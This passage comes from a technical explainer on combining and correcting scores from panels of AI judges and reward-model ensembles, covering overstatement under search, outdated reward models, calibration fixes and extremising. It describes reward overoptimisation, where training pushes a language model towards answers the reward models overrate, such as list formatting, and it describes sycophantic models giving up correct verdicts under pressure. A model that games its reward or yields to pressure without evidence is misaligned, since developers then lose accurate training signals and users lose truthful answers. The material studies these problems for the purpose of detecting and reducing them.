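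Very little outside information may be enough to prevent a large drop in accuracy. When Rentschler and Roberts showed their single evaluator the correct answer in 10% of training prompts, accuracy stayed stable over long training, and with 1% it declined only slightly. They used school mathematics, which has clear answers, so tasks such as essay writing may need more checks.

#### How search enlarges the overstatement

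Choosing the best of many answers favours answers with lucky errors. Afrin and Shihab bounded the expected overstatement, meaning the winner's consensus score minus its true quality. For normally distributed errors, and leaving aside any bias that applies equally to every answer to a prompt, the bound is

√(2 × σ² × ln K / m)

where σ² is the variance of one evaluator's error, K is the number of answers searched and m is the number of effective votes. The bound grows slowly, doubling as the search goes from 10 answers to 10,000. More evaluators reduce it only if they add effective votes. In one test by Afrin and Shihab, four reward models supplied about 1.5. At that number, the bound for a search of 32 answers is the same as a single evaluator's bound for 10, so a modest increase in search cancels the ensemble's advantage.

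They also compared rules for combining scores, using real scores from five evaluators that ranked 32 attempts at each of 120 mathematics problems. The chosen answer was correct for 10.0% of problems under the mean, 10.8% under both the minimum and the penalised score, and 7.5% with the best single evaluator. None of the alternatives differed reliably from the mean. The ensemble of five beat the average single evaluator by 2.8 percentage points and overstated the quality of its chosen answers less. The test had little power to separate the rules, because the model that wrote the attempts was very weak and only 41% of problems had a correct attempt.

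### Reward models that fall behind

Training also creates a delay that no rule for combining the reward models' scores can remove. The reward models all learned from answers the language model gave at the start of training, so they become outdated together as it changes, and their consensus lags behind how people would judge its new answers.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) showed that a reward model of limited size can remain wrong about a language model's new answers even with unlimited labels on old ones, because it fits best on the answers it was trained on. A KL penalty limits how far the language model drifts but does not repair an outdated reward (*Controllable AI*, 2026).

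Ackermann and colleagues tried to update the reward model without new labels. They periodically paused training and retrained the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current language model was more likely to write. On summaries of Reddit posts, a small model's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model. Across other models and a chatbot task, the gains ranged from about 3 to 28 points, each measured in a single run.

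The reweighting may explain only part of the improvement. At each pause, the researchers also started measuring the KL penalty from the latest language model instead of the original one. A separate run with only this change produced about two thirds of the improvement. To keep the weights stable, they had also flattened them so much that a comparison a billion times less likely under the current model would keep about 98% of its weight.

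#### Averaging the weights of several models

Running five reward models takes about five times as much computation as running one. In *WARM* (2024), Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues proposed training several reward models and averaging their weights, the numbers inside each network, to make a single model. The method relies on the observation that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network can be averaged this way and still work. *Merge and Guide* (2025) used models that predict rewards to steer a language model as it generates text, and found that merging their weights gave nearly the same results as averaging their predictions.

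A merged model should therefore respond to new evidence much as the mean does, including by diluting what only one member has learned. Developers also lose two protections by merging. They can't take a minimum or penalise disagreement, because the merged model produces only one score. They also can't use the more varied ensembles that performed best in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, because the merged members have to share a pretraining run.

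#### Repeated retraining

The most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons and retrain, but keeping older reward models can make the ensemble slower to reflect the new data. Suppose reward models from three earlier rounds give a trick answer 2 points, and the latest, trained on new comparisons, gives it −2. The ensemble's mean score is still 1, while its minimum drops to −2 immediately. If people instead come to value a style that the older models score at −2 and the latest scores at 2, the mean is −1 and the minimum stays at −2 until developers retire every older model.

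Wolf and colleagues compared ways of reusing earlier data and reward models over four rounds of simulated feedback. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and most methods improved little after the third round. Training one new reward model on the comparisons from every round worked best. Averaging the old and new reward models' scores or weights did no better overall than using the latest model alone. With larger reward models, though, taking the mean or minimum of their scores came close to the pooled-data result by the fourth round.

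Pooling also slows the response to new data, because by the fourth round only a quarter of the comparisons are new. This did no harm in these experiments because the simulated judge's preferences never changed, so old labels stayed correct. Real preferences can change, and *Controllable AI* describes research in which giving old preference data steadily less weight coped with such changes, while a standard method that weighted all the data equally got worse.

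Retraining the reward model late may not undo the damage to the language model. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting the language model from its original version in every round. When they instead continued from the previous round's model, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even with newer reward models.

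Several recent methods shorten the delay by updating the reward model and the language model together. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes updating a reward model before each training step so that its scores suit the language model's current output. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) also alternates the two updates, and reports that earlier methods of this kind collapsed after a number of batches. It fixed this with a small change to how the language model learns, so frequent updating alone was not enough. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) also lets the reward model improve by self-supervision on the language model's new answers. Such updates may keep scores consistent, but Afrin and Shihab's argument implies that, without new human judgements, they cannot reliably reveal an error that all the scores share.

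### Errors that training selects for

The comparison with economic forecasters fails here because training moves a language model towards whatever answers the ensemble overrates. Inflation doesn't shift towards values that a consensus forecast gets wrong, so an economist can treat many of the forecast's mistakes as chance.

Picking the highest-scoring of several random answers causes less trouble than training on the scores. If the consensus has the right gain for answers of that kind, the winner's expected quality equals its score, however many answers compete. Training changes the kind of answers the model produces, so a gain that was right at the start stops being right.

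The panel of nine independent judges has a consensus coefficient of +0.20, so on ordinary answers each one-point rise in the consensus goes with 1.2 points of real improvement. Suppose training then leads the model to use lists, which all nine judges overrate, and half of each further point comes from list formatting that adds nothing. The other half still brings improvement at the old rate, so each point now goes with 0.6 points of real improvement. The coefficient falls to −0.40, so the consensus now moves too far instead of too little, even though the judges have not changed.

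A developer who had measured a coefficient of +0.20 before training might amplify the consensus to correct its slowness. Multiplying every reward by 1.2 has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty by a sixth, which would speed up the exploitation. The coefficient therefore has to be measured on the current model's answers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) similarly recommends tracking disagreement and the spread of scores as the language model changes, looking for answers with unusually high rewards but weak independent support, and testing the trained model on measures other than the reward that trained it.

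## Correcting the members and then the consensus

An operator should correct reading noise first, then the individual judges, then the consensus. Each correction changes the coefficients that the next one relies on, so the operator should measure them again after every step.

The regression already supplies the basic correction. If errors average b times the revision, the best guess at the true value, leaving aside the regression's constant, is

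corrected score = old score + (1 + b) × revision

With b at −0.33, a judge that moved from 5 to 8 should have moved to 7. But the formula corrects for whatever b measured, including reading noise, the wording of the prompt and mistakes in the answer key.

### Averaging repeated runs

The nine rational judges with reading noise had an individual coefficient of −0.25 on single runs, although none of them overreacted. If the operator averages four runs of each judge, before and after the log, the coefficient is −0.10, and with ten runs it is about −0.05. If the operator instead shrank every revision by a quarter, the judges' underlying gain would fall from the correct 0.5 to 0.375. With the noise removed, the consensus coefficient would then rise from +0.80 to +1.40.

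Averaging runs also improves accuracy. In *AIA Forecaster*, averaging ten runs cut the Brier score, the mean squared error of a probability, from 0.1182 to 0.1140. The median and the trimmed mean did about as well. On another set of questions, most of the improvement came from the first five runs. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger reduction of 6.6% from ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search.

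Averaging more runs does not remove mistakes that a judge repeats across runs, and the averaged scores can be slow to adjust, like a panel's consensus. The operator should therefore remeasure the individual coefficient on the averaged scores and use the same number of runs in daily work as in the test.

### Changing what a judge sees

If a judge sticks too closely to its earlier verdict, the operator can have it reassess all the evidence in a new conversation. Gemma overreacted to opposing advice in this setup, so the operator should also test for overreaction.

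A judge that rereads everything may also be sensitive to the order of the evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand et al., 2026) gave models up to 16 experimental results about a biological hypothesis and asked how likely the hypothesis was to be true. Some models gave extra weight to results they read early, and reasoning in text before answering reduced this effect. An operator who already averages several runs can shuffle the evidence between them without adding more runs.

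Operators can also remove pressure before it reaches a judge. Software can pass on the test log without the developer's demands, keep only one copy of a repeated objection, and drop appeals to experts nobody can identify. When two reviewers disagree, the software can present both arguments side by side, the format in which Kim and Khashabi's models gained the most accuracy.

Removing too many source labels is a risk, because the source of a claim can be evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four small open-weight models on questions they had first answered wrongly. Qwen3 8B corrected 54% of its mistakes on average when given a reference note that supported the right answer, but only 40% when the same note was presented as the user's opinion. The other three models also corrected fewer mistakes when the note was presented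 as opinion. A sensible rule is to keep the source labels that the operator can verify and remove the rest.

### Shrinking the revisions that remain

Igoe and colleagues also measured how far to shrink updates by comparing each change in a model's log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, with the change in how often such hypotheses turned out to be true. The slope of this relationship is 1 when updates are the right size and below 1 when they are too large, so the slope minus 1 corresponds to the individual coefficient.

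Every model had a slope below 1. Qwen3-30B, answering without reasoning, had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also overreacted, but less. These models were assessing scientific hypotheses rather than another model's work, but that task resembles reading a test log more than forecasting rows of numbers does.

Multiplying every update by the slope makes updates the right size on average, but particular kinds of update can still be wrong. For example, the judge that starts at 60% goes to 95% when a program passes its tests and to 5% when it fails, where Bayes' rule gives 82% and 18%. Multiplying its log-odds updates by 0.43 lowers the first answer to 82% but raises the second to 26% instead of 18%. The second needs a factor of 0.58. A judge that reacted to advice as Gemma did would need a factor of about 0.4 for contradictions and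 0.9 for confirmations.

Shrinking also can't correct a judge's errors about which evidence matters. When Igoe and colleagues rescaled a model's probabilities after the fact, its calibration came close to that of a trained model, but its ranking of the hypotheses stayed the same.

### Retraining a judge, and what it can break

Fine-tuning on the best possible forecasts removed nearly all of the overreaction in Qwen3-32B's forecasts of artificial data. Code review has no formula for the best revision, but training can use known outcomes instead. Igoe and colleagues rewarded a model with 1 minus the squared error of its probability, which is highest on average when the stated probability matches the true frequency. The slope rose from 0.13 to 0.89, which was statistically indistinguishable from 1.

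Training for accuracy alone does not guarantee revisions of the right size. A version that Igoe and colleagues trained as a classifier had the most accurate probabilities overall, but its slope was only 0.41. When they trained this version on two fields of biology and tested it on a third, its calibration carried over but its skill at ranking hypotheses did not. In every field, half of the hypotheses were true, which may have made the calibration easier to transfer. A judge trained on one kind of code therefore needs to be tested again before it reviews another kind.

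#### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

Training a judge to resist pressure can make it ignore evidence. Ma and colleagues trained four models to keep a correct answer when a user merely insisted on a wrong one, then tested them on four datasets. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the models gave in less often. But in nine of those 12, they also became worse at using evidence to correct their mistakes, on at least one of two measures. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave in 33 percentage points less often, but when given reference notes, it corrected its mistakes 54 points less often.

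Conversely, training the models to accept evidence made them more likely to give in to pressure. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B corrected its mistakes 15 percentage points more often but gave in to pressure 12 points more often. Training for both aims at once still failed to improve both in seven of the 16 combinations. One reason may be that the two behaviours rely on many of the same neurons. Of the 50 neurons most involved in each, 38% to 90% were shared, depending on the model and dataset.

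The conflict may be weaker in larger models and when the operator changes only the prompt. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations with a simulated user who pressed for agreement. An instruction to put accuracy first cut sycophantic failures by 24 to 57 percentage points. No model broke the rule that it should change its view when new evidence warrants it, but none broke it without the instruction either, so the rule may have been easy to satisfy. The instruction made many replies colder, but this matters less for a judge than for a chat assistant.

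An operator who tries either method should track how often a judge abandons a correct verdict when pressured without evidence, and how often it corrects a wrong verdict when given sound evidence.

### Why the members come first

In the nine-judge example with a signal noise of 1 and a θ of 0.5, each judge has a gain of 0.75, but the correct gain is 0.5. The individual coefficient of −0.33 implies that the operator should cut every revision by a third. This makes each judge right given its own reading but makes the consensus much slower. The table shows the effect of the correction on nine independent judges and on a panel with 2.18 effective votes. Errors are the consensus's mean squared errors, on a scale where true quality has variance 1.

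| Stage | Individual coefficient | Consensus coefficient, nine independent judges | Error | Consensus coefficient, 2.18 effective votes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.33 | +0.20 | 0.13 | −0.09 | 0.32 |
| Members' revisions cut by a third | 0 | +0.80 | 0.28 | +0.37 | 0.36 |
| Consensus revision then enlarged | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.31 |

Correcting only the members would improve the individual judges but make the panel worse, so the operator also has to correct the consensus. With nine independent judges, this means multiplying the consensus revision by 1.8, which raises the gain from 0.5 to the 0.9 that all nine readings warrant. With 2.18 effective votes, the factor is about 1.4 because the readings contain less independent evidence.

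Measuring both coefficients at the start and then applying both corrections also fails. The independent panel's original coefficient of +0.20 suggests a factor of 1.2. Applying that factor after the members' revisions have shrunk gives a gain of only 0.6 and leaves a coefficient of +0.50. With 2.18 effective votes, the original coefficient of −0.09 suggests cutting the consensus revision by 9%, but the revision should be enlarged by 37% once the members are corrected.

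Someone who uses only the mean score could skip correcting these members. Multiplying the original consensus revision by 1.2 produces the same gain of 0.9, because scaling every member's revision by one factor and then the mean revision by another is the same as scaling the original mean revision by the product of the two. Correcting the members is worthwhile when they overreact by different amounts or to different kinds of evidence, when the panel votes or takes a median, or when someone acts on individual scores.

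### Enlarging the consensus revision

For scores, the operator applies the formula at the start of this section, using the consensus coefficient measured after correcting the members. If the consensus falls from 8 to 7 and b is 0.8, the corrected score is 6.2. Large revisions can take the result off the scale. A fall from 8 to 3 would give −1, so a panel that scores from 1 to 10 needs to limit corrected scores to that range. The operator should also check the fit separately for large revisions.

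Probabilities need a different formula because they can't pass 0% or 100%. Extremising usually works on the log-odds:

corrected log-odds = starting log-odds + d × (average log-odds − starting log-odds)

A value of d above 1 moves the result further from the starting probability. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, cite Baron and colleagues (2014) for two reasons to do this. Averaging compresses probabilities towards the middle of the scale, and people who hold partly separate evidence would be more confident if they could combine it. Satopää and colleagues (2014) reduced the adjustment to a single number and, in later work, related its best value to how much the forecasters' information differs.

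The best value of d depends on how many separate clues the judges saw. For the five judges who all reported 90%, it is 2.5 if each had a separate clue, which gives the right answer of 99.6%. It is 1 if they had two clues between them, and 0.5 if they all saw the same clue. A commonly used value, the square root of 3 (about 1.73), gives 97.8% in all three cases.

Measured results vary too. In *AIA Forecaster*, that value cut the Brier score of a ten-run average from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than the averaging produced. When Yuan and colleagues applied it to single forecasts, the score got 1.7% worse. This may be because a single forecast has no loss from averaging to correct, but the two studies also used different questions and forecasters. Fitted factors also improved the score in *AIA Forecaster*, to 0.1071 when the developers fitted the factor to the same benchmark and to 0.1104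 when they fitted it to another.

Many published versions of the formula leave out the starting probability, which amounts to assuming it is 50%. Suppose only 10% of programs have a certain flaw, and a log raises the panel's average probability of the flaw from 10% to 30%. With a d of 1.73, extremising from 50% lowers the 30% to 19%, which undoes more than half of the revision, while extremising from 10% raises it to 54%.

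### Weights that allow for shared mistakes

Kohli's panel gained little from reweighting, but the methods in that test did not model what makes judges err together. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to model this without knowing any right answers. CARE uses how the judges' scores vary together over many answers to separate links between particular judges from influences shared by many judges. It assumes the strongest shared influence is quality and treats the others, such as length or style, as distractions. One version weights the judges by how closely their scores follow the quality influence. A second version, for tasks where quality falls into categories, uses more of the pattern in the scores.

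Zhao and colleagues tested panels of 11 to 20 small models on 12 datasets. The largest reported cut in error over a majority vote was 26.8%. On six scoring datasets, the cuts over the plain mean ranged from 5% to 33%. The published average of 17% pools errors measured on different scales, so one dataset with very large numbers dominates it. Averaging the six percentages gives about 15%.

CARE also reduced one kind of unwarranted revision. When the experimenters added a fake citation to an answer, the plain mean of the judges' scores moved by 0.33 points on a ten-point scale, and CARE's score moved by 0.23. But the version that only weights judges did worse than the plain mean on three of the six classification and preference datasets, while the second version beat it on all six.

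CARE assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. It needs an assumption like this because, as Afrin and Shihab proved, scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If the judges all respond more to length than to quality, CARE will treat length as quality and give more weight to the judges that favour it most. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the assumption against a small set of human ratings, and an operator should do so before relying on the weights.

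An operator who has questions with known answers can fit the weights directly. Peng and colleagues did this for 1,121 pairs of language-model forecasters, fitting on half of the data and testing on the other half. The weighted average matched or beat both members in 96% of pairs, compared with 66% for equal weights. The weights did not have to add up to 1, so the method could also enlarge or shrink the result. Using three to five models instead of two did not consistently help.

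### Pooling the evidence

Rescaling the consensus is a guess at what the judges would conclude if they combined their evidence, and the guess is unnecessary if they can combine it. If every judge in the nine-judge example could see all nine readings, the right gain would be 0.9 for each judge and for the consensus. The operator would then have to drop the factor of 1.8, since keeping it would raise the gain to 1.62.

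Sharing reasons seems to work better than sharing numbers alone. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts after reading its forecasts and reasoning on about seven related questions. This reduced the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with only 2.7% when the reasoning was left out. A version that instead read ten runs on the same question reduced it by 8.9%, so the related questions were not essential. Simply averaging ten runs reduced it by 6.6%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 9.3%.

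*AIA Forecaster* reports a similar contrast. A model that worked only from the ten existing forecasts scored 0.1168, worse than the 0.1140 scored by their plain mean. The supervising model, which could search for more evidence, did better than the mean, scoring 0.1125. Its revision replaced the mean only when it reported high confidence, which limited the harm from bad revisions.

If a panel of nine judges relies on a summary by one person or model, and that summary describes a harmless warning as a crash, all nine will make the same mistake. Sharing the relevant log lines along with the summary lets the judges check it.

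An operator can also give judges different tools or different parts of a long log. The panel then has more evidence but is slower relative to that evidence. In the example, going from 2.18 to nine effective votes lowers the best possible error from 0.31 to 0.10, but only if the operator also raises the consensus factor from 1.4 to 1.8 or lets the judges exchange what they found.

### Keeping the consensus out of view

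Showing members the consensus makes them agree more but doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 13 models forecast companies' earnings from their quarterly reports. The prompts included the analysts' consensus and asked for either a direct forecast or an adjustment to that consensus. Asking for an adjustment raised the share of forecasts inside the analysts' range from 41.1% to 59.5%, but it also increased the error against reported earnings. The models beat the best individual analyst about 7 percentage points less often.

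Both prompts contained the consensus, so this experiment shows the effect of making it the starting point, not of revealing it. Schoenegger and colleagues tested revealing a consensus and found that averaging it in afterwards worked better. A panel's own consensus is likely to help less than an outside one because it contains no information from outside the panel. The operator should collect every score before revealing any of them. If there is a second round, the judges should exchange observations rather than scores, such as which input crashed the program.

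### How amplification enlarges a shared error

A factor that enlarges justified revisions enlarges mistaken ones by the same proportion. If all nine judges misread a warning and lower their scores by 1 point, a factor of 1.8 turns this into a fall of 1.8 points. In a panel with 2.18 effective votes, all nine judges share about 85% of the noise variance left in the mean. Applying the factor for independent judges to that panel gives an error of 0.38, compared with 0.36 if the corrected members' mean is left unchanged.

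Extremising can make a unanimous panel overconfident, even though unanimity is a tempting reason to do it. Unanimous verdicts in Kohli's data were right 90.9% of the time, so a panel that reported 90% on those items would have been almost perfectly calibrated. Extremising by a factor of 1.73 would have raised the 90% to 97.8% and worsened the Brier score from about 0.083 to 0.087.

The damage is greater when developers train a model on the score. Suppose every judge overrates an answer by one point. With a KL penalty of 1, training makes that answer 2.7 times as likely as it should be, relative to a correctly scored one. Multiplying the reward by 1.8 raises this to about 6 times. Pulipaka and colleagues warn against using even their unamplified judge as a reward, since a model would learn to satisfy the judge's interpretation of the rules. An amplified consensus may be suitable for a report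 to people, but it should not be used as a training reward.

### From test result to repair

The operator should work down this table and repeat the test after each repair.

| Test result | Repair | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The negative individual coefficient shrinks when a second run serves as the instrument | Average several runs of each judge | Runs that notice different faults can make the average slow |
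| Judges move too little when they can see their old verdict | Hide it and ask for a fresh assessment | They may overreact to contradictions |
| Judges change correct verdicts under pressure that contains no evidence | Remove the pressure from the prompt | They may lose real evidence or stop accepting corrections |
| The individual coefficient is still negative | Shrink revisions, with separate factors if needed, or retrain on outcomes | The consensus becomes slower |
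| The consensus is slow, but the mean of the stored scores is not | Replace the vote or median with the mean | One bad score has more influence |
| The consensus is slow and judges hold different evidence | Let them share it, or enlarge the consensus revision | A shared mistake grows too |
| The consensus overreacts after the members' repairs | Shrink its revision and look for more independent judges or evidence | The shared mistake remains, only smaller |
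| The consensus coefficient is near zero | Leave the consensus alone | Opposite errors may be cancelling out |

### Fitting, checking and repeating

A correction that the operator fits and tests on the same cases will look better than it is. This routine guards against that:

1. Divide the finished cases at random into a fitting half and a checking half. Keep all the scores for a program together, and keep programs written to the same specification together. Peng and colleagues' main split could put parts of one question on both sides, which may have flattered their fitted weights. In their comparisons by subject, they kept the parts together.
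2. On the fitting half, settle the number of runs and the prompt, then estimate the factors for the members. Apply those factors and recompute the consensus before estimating its own factor. With 100 programs and 2.18 effective votes, the idealised panel gives a consensus factor of 1.37 with a standard error of about 0.09.
3. Fix every setting and run the corrected panel on the checking half. Both coefficients should be near zero, and the mean squared error should be lower than before. If the error has not fallen, keep the original panel, even if the coefficients look better.
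4. Check the corrected panel on cases where the judges are likely to share a mistake, such as recent changes to a software library. Average performance can hide the damage that amplification does there.
5. Repeat the routine on fresh cases after any change to a judge's model, the prompt, the format of the evidence or the combining rule. Until the new results are in, report the uncorrected mean, because the old factors describe a panel that no longer exists.

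If the operator uses the checking half to choose among several repairs, that half has become part of the fitting, so the final check needs cases that were not used in the choice.
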